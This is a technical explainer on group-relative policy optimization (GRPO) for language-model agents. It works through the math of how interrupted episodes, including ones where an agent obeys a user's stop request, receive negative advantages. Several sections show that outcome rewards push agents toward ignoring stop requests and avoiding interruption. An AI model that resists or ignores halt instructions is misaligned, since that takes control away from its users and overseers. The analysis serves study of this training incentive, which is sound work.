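# Group-relative advantages and the implicit penalty on zero-reward episodes

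## Training agents by comparing attempts at the same task

Group-relative training is a reinforcement learning method for language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces output, a grader scores it, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring output more likely. In the group-relative version, the model attempts the same task several times, and the program compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Researchers developed the method on mathematics problems and now apply it to agents, which are models that run commands, edit files or search the web over many steps. Some attempts end before the agent has finished because a machine crashes, a time limit runs out or a person asks the agent to halt. These attempts usually score zero. When the group's average is above zero, the comparison turns that zero into a penalty, even if the scoring rule doesn't include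 one.

### Policies, episodes and outcome rewards

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given all the text so far. It writes by sampling from those probabilities, one token at a time. In reinforcement learning, this rule for choosing tokens is called a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. Training a policy only changes how likely it is to produce each token after a given text.

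*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual description of an agent's policy running in a loop. The model receives a task prompt and writes an output, such as a tool call, which is text that a surrounding program executes. The environment sends back a result and the model writes again, repeating this until it gives a final response. One complete run, from the prompt to the end of the transcript, is an episode, which many papers call a "trajectory" or "rollout". The transcript contains both the model's own tokens and text returned by tools, but training adjusts only the probabilities of the model's own tokens.

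An outcome reward comes once, at the end of an episode. In *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026), it is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and training aims to maximise its expected value, which equals the probability of success. For a coding agent, the grader can be a test suite. The software-engineering system *SWE-Master* (2026) starts from a reward of 1 if the agent's patch passes every required test and 0 otherwise. Under this reward, an agent that nearly solves the task gets the same 0 as one that goes wrong in its first step.

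### The policy gradient and the baseline

One number at the end of an episode has to change the probabilities of thousands of tokens. The rule that does this is the policy gradient. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the expected reward,

$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau),$$

where $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of the episode $\tau$ under the current policy and $R(\tau)$ is its reward. Nobody can sum over all possible episodes. But $\nabla p_\theta$ equals $p_\theta\nabla\log p_\theta$, and this identity turns the gradient into an average over episodes that the model actually samples:

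$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big].$$

Here $a_t$ is the $t$-th token that the model wrote and $h_t$ is everything in the transcript before it. The environment's behaviour drops out because it does not depend on $\theta$.

Each term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ is a direction in which to move the parameters to make this token more probable in this context, and the factor in front is a weight. A positive weight moves the parameters in that direction, while a negative weight moves them the opposite way and makes the token less probable. The size of the weight determines how far they move. The update does not take into account what the token meant or whether it had anything to do with the result.

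With the raw reward as the weight, the rule is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose a grader gives a reward of 10 for a failure and 11 for a success. Every weight is then positive, so each update raises the probability of whatever the model sampled, failures almost as much as successes. Over enough samples, successes still become more likely, because probabilities must sum to one and the tokens with larger weights gain at the expense of the rest. In any single batch, though, the useful difference of 1 is small compared with the 10 that every sample receives, so the update depends heavily on which attempts were sampled.

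The remedy is to subtract a reference value, the baseline, from the reward before using it. Shen and colleagues give the reason that such a subtraction is harmless on average. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid h)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Subtracting a baseline from the reward does not change the expected update if the baseline does not depend on the sampled token. The baseline only multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability, which averages to zero. A baseline near the typical reward removes much of the variance in the update. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, the signed weight that an episode or token carries in the update.

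### From a critic to a group mean

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for robot simulations and video games. PPO gets its baseline from a learned value function, which in language-model training is usually a second network called the critic. While the policy learns to act, the critic learns to predict how much reward is still to come from any given point in an episode, by reducing the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that follow. The advantage of an action is roughly the reward that follows it minus the critic's prediction at that point, so different tokens in one episode can have different advantages. If an agent breaks the build halfway through, for example, a good critic's prediction falls at that step, and PPO penalizes that step.

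For language models this is expensive. The critic is typically about as large as the policy itself, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out. It is also hard to train, since only the last token usually receives a score while the critic has to be accurate at every token. That paper, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, proposed Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic. GRPO samples a group of $G$ episodes from the same prompt, collects their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and sets the advantage of episode $i$ to

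$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The group mean replaces the critic's prediction, and the standard deviation rescales the result. An episode's baseline therefore depends on the rewards of its siblings, the other episodes in its group, and on its own reward. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that including the episode's own reward is harmless, because subtracting the full group mean gives $(G-1)/G$ times the advantage obtained by subtracting the siblings' mean. They treat the division by the standard deviation as the contested step.

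Without a critic, GRPO with an outcome reward computes only one advantage per episode. As *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) explains, every token the model wrote receives that advantage, including reasoning and tool calls. A good diagnosis in step 3 therefore gets the same weight as a typing error in step 40.

Two further parts of GRPO keep the updates small. One is clipping, inherited from PPO. A training program often takes several update steps on one batch of episodes, and after the first step the policy differs slightly from the one that produced them. For each token, the program tracks the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Once that ratio has passed a limit in the direction the advantage favours (above 1.2 or below 0.8, in a common setting), moving it further does not increase the objective. Schulman and colleagues tested this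 on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. Clipping at that setting averaged 0.82, while the same objective without clipping or any other restraint averaged −0.39. That average was negative because the unrestrained version failed badly on one task, the half-cheetah.

The other is the KL term, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually a copy from before reinforcement learning began. Earlier work with PPO subtracted this penalty from the reward, but *DeepSeekMath* put it in the loss so that it wouldn't affect the comparison between attempts at the same task. Some later systems, including SWE-Master, leave it out. Clipping and the KL term limit how far an episode's advantage can move the model, but they don't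 change the advantage's sign.

### How the method spread

*DeepSeekMath* reported moderate gains from GRPO. With 64 sampled answers per question, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the method famous. It used the same advantage formula with 16 answers per question and simple rule-based rewards for correctness and format. One of its models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained with reinforcement learning without the usual first stage of imitating worked examples. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

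The method then spread to agents. In May 2026, *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) described GRPO as the predominant algorithm in recent research on reinforcement learning for agents. Large open models partly support this. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes training on coding and search tasks with several episodes per problem and the group's mean reward as the baseline. Neither GLM-5 nor SWE-Master divides by the standard deviation, so "GRPO" in current agent training often means a close variant of the original formula.

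Some recent work has moved away from groups. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, object that a group has to wait for its slowest episode, which causes long delays when one episode takes twenty steps and another takes three hundred. They went back to one episode per prompt and a critic. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, their method raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 23.0% to 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for an improved GRPO, and the developers of GLM-5.2 adopted it for that model's agent training. Comparison within a group is still the usual method in 2026 and a fair default assumption about a published agent-training recipe, but some recipes use a critic instead.

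### Three kinds of interrupted episode

An episode counts as interrupted if something external ends it before the agent finishes the task, or if the model ends it because someone asked it to stop. These cases differ in how much the model's own tokens contribute to ending the episode.

Episodes sometimes halt for reasons unrelated to the model's actions. SWE-Master runs its episodes in containers, which are isolated software environments, and hardware or storage faults occasionally keep a container from starting. *GLM-5* also reports that coding sandboxes sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Such halts are equally likely whatever the model writes. They can't always be identified from log files, because a sandbox that crashes when its host machine fails may leave the same error message as one that crashes when the agent fills the memory, and the model can influence only the second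 kind of crash.

Other halts depend on what the model does. Every training run has limits on time, tokens or steps, and some behaviour hits them more often. Early in SWE-Master's reinforcement learning, about 20% of episodes ran out of tokens or turns because the model kept writing and revising tests and never submitted its patch. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) describes a similar pressure on agents that write programs to train other models. Slow programs may time out, so training favours fast ones, and the average running time of the agent's programs fell drastically during training. This can happen even if the model doesn't know that a limit exists, because some of its habits lead to the limit more often than others.

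A stop request is an instruction to halt that arrives as text inside the episode. Suppose an agent is halfway through rewriting a payment module when it receives a message to stop and leave the rest. The message doesn't force the episode to end, so the model can write a short acknowledgement and finish, or it can keep editing. Unlike a crash, a halt of this kind consists of tokens the model produced, and those tokens receive a weight in the update like any others. SWE-Master's list of reasons for an episode's end includes voluntary submission, exhausted budgets, failed containers and server errors, but not an instruction to halt. An agent that obeyed one and submitted its half-finished patch would count as a voluntary submission that failed its tests.

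### Why all of them score zero

A grader that checks only whether the task was finished gives a score of 1 if it was and 0 otherwise. A wrong patch scores 0, and so does a patch left incomplete because of a crash, because the agent ran out of turns, or because the user told it to stop. Interrupted episodes therefore get a zero even if the designer never decided they should, and a designer who wants to score them differently has to add a rule for them.

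The default can even score finished work as a failure. SWE-Master reports that when patches from episodes that had run out of budget were later tested, about 24.3% of them already resolved the issue, but the agent had not submitted them. If that share also held in the early phase, when a fifth of all episodes hit a limit, roughly one attempt in twenty was a success with a score of 0. Average reward declined and training eventually collapsed, which led the team to change the reward.

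Older methods that use a critic distinguish episodes that finished from episodes that were cut off. Shen and colleagues state the convention that future value is zero at a true end, while for a truncated episode the critic estimates the remaining reward. An agent cut off one step from success would therefore get credit for being that close. GRPO has no critic to supply that estimate, so the truncated episode keeps whatever reward the grader returned.

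The effect of a zero reward on the model depends on the weight computed from it. If the raw reward were the weight, an episode with reward 0 would add nothing to the update. GRPO first subtracts the group's mean reward, which depends on how the other attempts at the task scored. If an agent gets a zero after stopping because its user told it to, those scores determine whether the update discourages stopping or has no effect on it.

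## How a reward of zero becomes a negative advantage

Take a group of $G$ episodes in which $k$ finish the task and score 1, while the other $G-k$ score 0. The group mean is $k/G$. Each success lies $1-k/G$ above the mean and each zero lies $k/G$ below it, so the variance is

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{G}\left[k\left(1-\frac{k}{G}\right)^2+(G-k)\left(\frac{k}{G}\right)^2\right]=\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}.$$

Dividing the two distances by $\sigma$ gives the only two advantages that GRPO can assign in such a group. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives them in terms of the success rate $k/G$. In terms of counts they are

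$$\hat A^{+}=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad \hat A^{-}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

The advantage of a zero is therefore negative as soon as one sibling succeeds. For groups of eight, the values are:

| Successes $k$ | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each zero | Group standard deviation $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.646 | −0.378 | 0.331 |
| 2 | +1.732 | −0.577 | 0.433 |
| 3 | +1.291 | −0.775 | 0.484 |
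| 4 | +1.000 | −1.000 | 0.500 |
| 5 | +0.775 | −1.291 | 0.484 |
| 6 | +0.577 | −1.732 | 0.433 |
| 7 | +0.378 | −2.646 | 0.331 |

If all eight episodes in the group receive the same reward, every advantage is 0. Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the standard deviation makes every nonzero advantage about 6% smaller.

An interrupted episode gets its largest penalty when every other episode in its group succeeds. In a group of $G$ episodes with $k$ successes, the positive and negative advantages each add up to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$ in magnitude. This total is the same for one success in a group of eight as for seven, but with seven successes a single zero receives the whole negative total instead of sharing it with six others. The penalty on a lone zero is $-\sqrt{G-1}$, which grows in magnitude with the group size. It is −3.87 for the 16 answers per question in DeepSeek-R1 and −7.94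 for the 64 in *DeepSeekMath*.

The number of successes varies from group to group, so the average penalty depends on how good the model is at the task. Suppose each of an interrupted episode's seven siblings succeeds independently with probability 0.9. Averaging over the possible values of $k$ gives an expected advantage of about −2.09. If that probability is 0.1, the expected advantage is about −0.23.

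*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with GRPO. It compares the advantages of the model's answers at the start of training and after 240 steps. As accuracy rose, most answers had advantages close to zero, while the few remaining wrong answers had large negative ones. Ordinary failures become rarer as a model improves, but machine faults and stop requests need not. Interrupted episodes could therefore receive a growing share of the large negative advantages on a task that the model has nearly mastered.

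### The same advantage for a halt and a mistake

The two formulas contain only $k$ and $G$, so neither the content of an episode nor the model's confidence affects the size of its advantage. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* about lucky guesses, which receive the same advantage as reasoned answers, but it applies equally to episodes with zero reward.

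Suppose eight agents attempt to rewrite the same payment module. Six succeed, one submits a patch that breaks a test, and one stops halfway because its user messaged it to stop. The last two both get a reward of zero and an advantage of −1.732. If the agent that stopped had ignored the message and finished the job, $k$ would have been 7, its advantage would have been +0.378, and the agent with the broken patch would have got −2.646. Under this reward, obeying the message lowers the obedient agent's advantage by 2.11 and reduces the penalty on the faulty patch.

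Clipping does little to reduce these differences. Wang and colleagues note that the token probabilities have not yet changed at the first update on a batch, so the full advantage enters the gradient.

### Why zero is not a neutral reward

A reward of 0 looks as if it should mean "no opinion", in contrast to a negative reward for bad behaviour. Under GRPO the distinction disappears. Multiply every reward in a group by a positive number $a$ and add a constant $b$. The mean becomes $a\mu+b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$, so

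$$\frac{(ar_i+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

*MO-GRPO* (2025) gives this proof. *SetGRPO* (2026) checks the result numerically by applying four such transformations to stored groups of responses while holding the policy fixed, and finds no systematic change in the training coefficients.

A grader that gives 11 for success and 10 for failure thus produces the same GRPO update as one that gives 1 and 0, or one that gives +1 and −1. Wang and colleagues use the +1 and −1 convention and derive the same two advantages. In a mixed group, giving interrupted episodes 0 to avoid punishing them therefore penalizes them exactly as much as giving −1 for every unfinished task.

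Making the reward for success smaller doesn't help either. *ViRA* (2026) considers a group of twelve in which one episode scores below the rest by an arbitrarily small amount. That episode's advantage is $-\sqrt{11}$, or −3.32, while a wrong answer in an evenly split group gets only −1. Programs often add a small constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero, so the result doesn't hold when the gap between rewards is as small as that constant.

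Dividing by $\sigma$ makes the advantage invariant to the scale of the rewards. The documentation for TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face, describes a setting that turns this division off. The size of the update then depends on the raw reward scale, but adding a constant to every reward still has no effect, because subtracting the mean removes it. To change the sign of an interrupted episode's advantage, a designer has to change its reward relative to the rewards of the other episodes in its group.

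### The group-standard-deviation identity

The advantages are weights on individual episodes. Bay and Yearick's identity shows what they do to the model when the program adds them up over a group. Let $s_i$ be the score vector of episode $i$, the sum of the gradients $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ over all the tokens the model wrote in it. Moving the parameters along $s_i$ makes that episode more probable. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average score vector of the $k$ successes and $\bar s_-$ the average for the $G-k$ zeros. For any mixed group, Bay and Yearick prove that the GRPO update is

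$$g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i s_i=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-).$$

The proof needs only the two advantages. The successes contribute $k\hat A^+\bar s_+$ to the sum and the zeros contribute $(G-k)\hat A^-\bar s_-$. Substituting the formulas gives

$$k\hat A^+=\sqrt{k(G-k)}=G\sigma,\qquad (G-k)\hat A^-=-\sqrt{k(G-k)}=-G\sigma,$$

and dividing by $G$ leaves $\sigma\bar s_+-\sigma\bar s_-$. The result describes the first update on a batch, before clipping has any effect. It also leaves out the KL term and any division by response length.

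The update moves the model towards the average successful episode and away from the average zero-reward episode, by an amount proportional to $\sigma$. This multiplier is largest for an evenly split group and equally small at $k=1$ and $k=7$, but the two cases differ in how many episodes are averaged in $\bar s_-$. An interrupted episode's score vector enters the update with weight −0.331 at $k=7$, where it is the only zero, and with weight −0.047 at $k=1$, where it is one of seven.

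The subtraction also means that behaviour shared by every episode is not penalised. Suppose all eight agents begin by writing the same command in response to the same prompt. The gradient for those tokens is the same vector in every episode, so it appears in both averages and cancels. The successes together reinforce the command as strongly as the interrupted episode discourages it.

Work later in the episode cancels less completely because the transcripts have diverged, and some behaviour has no counterpart among the successes. If only one agent received a stop request, only its transcript contains the request and the reply "I'll stop here", so nothing in $\bar s_+$ directly offsets a single update's push against those words. Whether such pushes accumulate over many updates depends on what the model would have scored by replying differently.

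### Which tokens carry the penalty

GRPO gives every token in an episode the same advantage, so it provides what Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call "inter-rollout credit" but "no intra-rollout credit". In an ordinary failure, at least some of the tokens contributed to the failure, but many did not. *InT* (2026) locates the first error in failed mathematical solutions and finds that many correct steps may come before it. *TAPO* (2026), a paper on search agents, uses the term "credit misassignment" when a tool call that could have led to a correct answer gets the same negative advantage as a useless one because both occurred in failing episodes. An interrupted episode, by contrast, may contain no mistake at all. If an agent writes thirty steps of sound code and then stops when asked, the code and the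 agreement to stop get the same weight, while the stop request gets none because the user wrote it.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) sums the advantages on all tool-call tokens in a version of GRPO that averages rewards over the turns of a conversation. In a mixed group, the sum is negative exactly when failed episodes contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones, even if most of the episodes succeeded. In training runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, the sum was negative in most batches. The share of tool calls that executed successfully fell during training, although the model kept using tools about as often. Accuracy rose at first, then dropped below that of a model trained without tools.

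The proposed remedy has three parts, one of which raises the advantages on tool-call tokens until their average is no longer negative. Together, the three parts improved the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.61 percentage points. This supports the diagnosis, but two of the parts add new training signals for tool use, so the gain can't be attributed only to removing the negative credit.

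Training penalizes agreeing to stop more consistently than calling a tool, because tool calls also appear in successful episodes, where they receive positive weight. An agent that agrees to stop and then does so hasn't finished the task, so in a mixed group its agreement always receives negative weight. The same words receive positive weight only if the agent writes them, keeps working and passes the tests.

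### Side effects on correct answers

Penalising every token of a failed episode can also make successful episodes less likely. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested this on mathematics problems with three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled eight answers to each problem and kept only the problems with both right and wrong answers. For each one, they applied a single GRPO update, measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers, and restored the original model before the next problem. The change was close to zero for many problems, and negative for a significant portion of those given to DeepSeek-1.5B, one of the three models, although one would expect it to be clearly positive.

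When the update was repeated with all negative advantages set to zero, the likelihood of the correct answers rose much more, several times as much on many of the problems where GRPO had done worst. The wrong answers to those problems were often nearly right. One problem asked how many odd primes lie below 30. A failed answer listed the primes and explained the method correctly, but then left out 29 and gave 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalized every token of that answer, including the reasoning it shared with the correct answers.

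The identity explains how this can happen. A small step of size $\eta$ along the update changes the average log-probability of the successes by approximately

$$\eta\,\sigma\left(\lVert\bar s_+\rVert^2-\bar s_+\cdot\bar s_-\right).$$

The first term is the gain from reinforcing the successes. The second is the loss from penalizing zero-reward episodes whose score vectors point in a similar direction. If the overlap $\bar s_+\cdot\bar s_-$ exceeds $\lVert\bar s_+\rVert^2$, the successes become less likely. If the overlap is negative, penalizing the zero-reward episodes makes the successes more likely, which fits the finding that some problems did better with the negative advantages than without them.

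Removing the penalty did not improve results in full training runs. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 41.14% with ordinary GRPO and 39.84% with positive advantages only. It averaged 41.94% when the penalty was reduced only on the tokens in wrong answers where it most lowered the probability of correct answers. The same method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average from 33.88% to 36.30%. These gains are modest, but they suggest that the negative weights are useful overall but applied too indiscriminately.

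*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) follows up the work on mathematics by studying models trained to answer questions with a search engine. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong episodes began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct episode. The probability of correct episodes began falling around step 60, while the average reward was still rising. After about step 120, the probability fell sharply, the gradients grew very large and training collapsed. When the researchers repeated the single-update test on checkpoints from steps 120 to 140, correct episodes became less likely for more than half of the questions.

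All four models in the study collapsed within 300 steps under ordinary GRPO. Adding a loss term that resists drops in the probability of episodes with non-negative advantages prevented the collapse, while a much weaker version of the term only delayed it from about step 200 to step 220. This is good evidence that the falling probabilities contribute to the collapse, but weaker evidence about the penalty on failed episodes. According to the study, unfamiliar text returned by the search engine also lowers the probabilities, and the extra term counteracts a decline from either cause.

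Neither study covered interrupted episodes, but these should tend to overlap strongly with successful ones. An agent stopped near the end of a task has usually done much the same work as the agents in its group that finished. If a group contains several such episodes, the update penalizes work that the successful episodes also needed.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Several methods try to assign credit more finely. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes one that uses a second model to find the first incorrect step in a failed answer, then rewards everything before that step and penalises the rest. An interrupted episode may have no incorrect step, so such a method could leave the episode's useful work unpenalised.

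Another approach compares individual actions. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, which keeps the usual episode advantage and adds a second one for each step. GiGPO finds environment states that occurred more than once in the group, such as the same page of search results in an online shop. For each of these states, it compares the rewards that followed the agents' different actions, discounting later rewards more. If one agent opened the right product from that page and another clicked through to the next page and failed, opening the product gets a higher step advantage than clicking to the next page.

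With a 7-billion-parameter model and groups of eight, GiGPO succeeded on 90.8% of ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, GiGPO's success rate was 72.8%, compared with 66.1% for GRPO. The gains depend on states recurring, and more than 65% of states in ALFWorld did. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the algorithm needs a rule for deciding when two states count as equivalent. This is hard for coding agents because two attempts rarely leave a repository in exactly the same condition. When no states match, the step advantage is zero and GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

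If matching works, GiGPO can compare obeying a stop request with ignoring it. Suppose four agents receive the request in the same state. Two stop and score 0, and two continue and pass the tests. With normalization by the standard deviation, stopping gets a step advantage of −1 and continuing gets +1. The request and everything before it were the same, so the difference reflects only the choice. GRPO spreads its penalty over the whole transcript, and GiGPO's comparison adds a further penalty on the decision to obey.

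GiGPO can also penalise the work an agent did before it was interrupted. It scores each step by the rewards that follow, which are all zero in an interrupted episode. A sound edit made ten steps before the halt therefore gets a lower step advantage than the same edit made from the same state by an agent that went on to finish. Comparing individual steps identifies the choice that led to the zero more precisely, but the zero still determines how that choice is scored. If the grader gave a higher reward for obeying the halt than for ignoring it, the same calculation would favour the agents that stopped.

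## Whether the penalty comes from the comparison or from the objective

The penalty comes from the objective, not from the comparison with the group. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, so training on raw rewards would push a model just as hard, on average, towards ignoring stop requests. This is true even though an episode in which the agent stops when asked has a raw reward of 0, and so adds nothing to the update unless the program subtracts the group mean, which makes its advantage negative.

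### Why a baseline leaves the average update unchanged

Let $s$ be the score vector of an episode, $R$ its reward and $b$ the baseline. The gradient of each token's log-probability averages to zero, and $s$ is a sum of such gradients, so $\mathbb{E}[s]=0$. If $b$ doesn't depend on what the model writes in this episode, the average of the product $b\,s$ is the product of the averages, and

$$\mathbb{E}[(R-b)\,s]=\mathbb{E}[R\,s]-\mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathbb{E}[R\,s]=\nabla_\theta J.$$

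Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the exact condition: the baseline may be random and depend on the prompt, but given the prompt it must be independent of the episode it is subtracted from. The mean reward of the other episodes in the group meets this condition. The full group mean doesn't, because it includes the episode's own reward, but using it just shortens the average update, by 12.5% in a group of eight.

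The proof still holds when episodes are interrupted. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) studies agents whose tools fail at random and points out that the environment affects an episode only through the text it returns, while the score vector contains only gradients for the model's own tokens. The score vector therefore averages to zero even if we fix in advance which faults will occur. The same is true for a stop request, which is also text from outside the model.

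The proof covers the advantage computed by subtracting the group mean alone. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which depends on the episode's own reward. This division can change the average update by giving some groups more weight than others.

### A model that obeys nine stop requests in ten

Suppose a model receives a stop request and obeys it with probability $c=0.9$, where $c=1/(1+e^{-\phi})$ is a sigmoid function of one parameter $\phi$. Obeying scores 0. If the model ignores the request, it finishes the task with probability 0.8 and scores 1. The expected reward and its gradient are

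$$J=0.8\,(1-c)=0.08,\qquad \frac{dJ}{d\phi}=-0.8\,c\,(1-c)=-0.072.$$

The gradient is negative, so training lowers $\phi$ and makes obedience less likely. This calculation contains no baseline and no group.

The same number can be built up from the three things that can happen. The score is $1-c=0.1$ when the model obeys and $-c=-0.9$ when it doesn't. Multiplying each outcome's probability by its score and by the reward minus the baseline gives its contribution to the gradient:

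| Outcome | Probability | Score | Baseline 0 | Baseline 0.08 | Baseline 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 0.90 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.0072 | −0.0720 |
| Ignores and succeeds | 0.08 | −0.9 | −0.0720 | −0.06624 | −0.0144 |
| Ignores and fails | 0.02 | −0.9 | 0 | +0.00144 | +0.0144 |
| Total | 1.00 | | −0.0720 | −0.0720 | −0.0720 |

Without a baseline, the whole gradient comes from episodes in which the model ignores the request and is rewarded. No update penalises obeying, but each of these episodes makes ignoring the request more likely and obeying less likely by the same amount. With a baseline of 0.08, the model's average reward in this situation, a tenth of the gradient appears as a negative weight on obeying.

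If none of the siblings had received a request and each finished the task with probability 0.8, they would supply a baseline of 0.8 on average. This is closer to the payment-module example, where only one agent was told to stop. The contributions from ignoring the request now cancel, so the entire gradient appears as a penalty on obeying. Someone reading the training logs would see obedient episodes penalized here but untouched in the first case, although the average effect on the model is identical.

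*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes methods that deliberately raise the baseline, which lowers every advantage in the group by the same amount. In the stop-request example, this shifts part of the gradient from the ignored requests to the obeyed ones without changing the sum. Ignoring a request earns an average reward of 0.8 and obeying it earns zero, so the objective already disfavours obeying before any comparison within the group.

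The strength of this push depends on how often the model tries the alternative. The gradient is −0.2 at $c=0.5$ and about −0.0008 at $c=0.999$, so a model that almost always obeys is hardly pushed at all on average.

### What the baseline does change

Training runs can differ even when their average updates are equal. With $c=0.99$ and a batch of 100 stop requests, the model has about a 37% chance of obeying all of them. Without a baseline, such a batch doesn't move $\phi$. With a baseline of 0.8, each of the 100 obedient episodes pushes $\phi$ down a little, so the pushes are smaller and more frequent than they are without a baseline.

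*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that such differences can affect where training ends up. With a small baseline, an agent tends to repeat whatever it has already tried, which the paper calls committal behaviour. With a larger baseline, the agent is less likely to repeat its earlier choices, so it learns more slowly but is less likely to get stuck. In one experiment, two baselines produced the same gradient variance but qualitatively different learning curves, and every run with the larger baseline reached the optimal policy. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise attributes the benefit of baselines to less aggressive updates, beyond the reduction in variance.

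Both papers analyse much simpler problems than language-model training, so their results are only suggestive here. But if the reward gives 0 for stopping, the "optimal" policy is to ignore a request to stop. A model might still obey such requests because it seldom sampled anything else during training, and a baseline that keeps an agent from settling on a policy too early would make that less likely.

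The proof also requires that the policy being updated generated the episodes. In practice, the episodes often come from a slightly older copy, or from separate software that computes slightly different probabilities. Programs correct for this by multiplying each update by the kind of probability ratio used in clipping, and they usually cap the ratio. Han and Hu show that with a capped ratio, adding a constant to every reward changes the average update. When the program applies the ratio token by token, subtracting the group mean generally introduces a bias unless the program also centres the scores. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) finds that a suitable constant shift in the baseline then acts like an extra training term that pulls the model towards the policy that produced the data.

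Suppose the model wrote its episodes at $c=0.9$, has since moved to $c=0.85$, and the program applies no correction. The rewards contribute −0.068 to the average update of $\phi$, and the baseline contributes $-0.05\,b$, which is −0.004 for a baseline of 0.08 and −0.04 for a baseline of 0.8. Here the comparison does create some penalty of its own, but it amplifies whatever change has already happened rather than penalising obedience as such. If the model had moved to $c=0.95$ instead, the baseline's contribution would have been positive and would have favoured obeying.

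### Interruptions the model cannot influence

The incentive in the example exists because the model decides whether the interruption takes effect. More generally, let $i$ be the probability that an episode is interrupted and $p$ the probability of success if it isn't. With a reward of 0 for interrupted episodes,

$$J=(1-i)\,p,\qquad \nabla_\theta J=(1-i)\,\nabla_\theta p-p\,\nabla_\theta i.$$

The first term improves the model's performance on its task. The second lowers the probability of interruption and grows with $p$, so a more capable model is trained more strongly to avoid interruption. For the stop request, $i$ is $c$ and $p$ is fixed at 0.8, so only the second term remains.

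If a machine crashes with a fixed probability $q$ whatever the model writes, $\nabla_\theta i$ is zero. The gradient becomes $(1-q)\nabla_\theta p$, which points in the same direction as without crashes but is shorter. With $q=0.2$, the model learns as if the learning rate were a fifth lower. Trying to resist crashes would not increase its reward, since none of its actions affect them.

Individual episodes can still get large negative advantages in this case. Sakib considers a grader that wrongly gives some correct episodes a zero. If this happens to one of eight correct episodes, that episode gets the full penalty for being the only zero in its group. With an error rate of 10%, such spurious differences appear in 57% of groups of eight correct episodes. Yet Sakib proves that for the mean-only advantage, the average gradient is exactly $1-q$ times the gradient without errors, where $q$ is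 the error rate. The errors affect correct episodes at random, so the groups in which a behaviour gets its proper reward offset the penalties it gets in others.

The remaining factor is noise, which Sakib tried to reduce by giving every episode in a group the same schedule of random faults, so that no episode is compared with a luckier one. On saved checkpoints of a 2-billion-parameter agent, this lowered a measure of gradient variance by 21 to 30% for grading errors and by 40 to 63% for tool faults. The effect on learning was much less clear. With tool faults, agents trained on shared schedules finished with a success rate 5.1 percentage points higher, averaged over three pairs of runs, but they fell short of the improvement in the learning curve that Sakib had registered as the main test. With grading errors, the learning curves barely differed.

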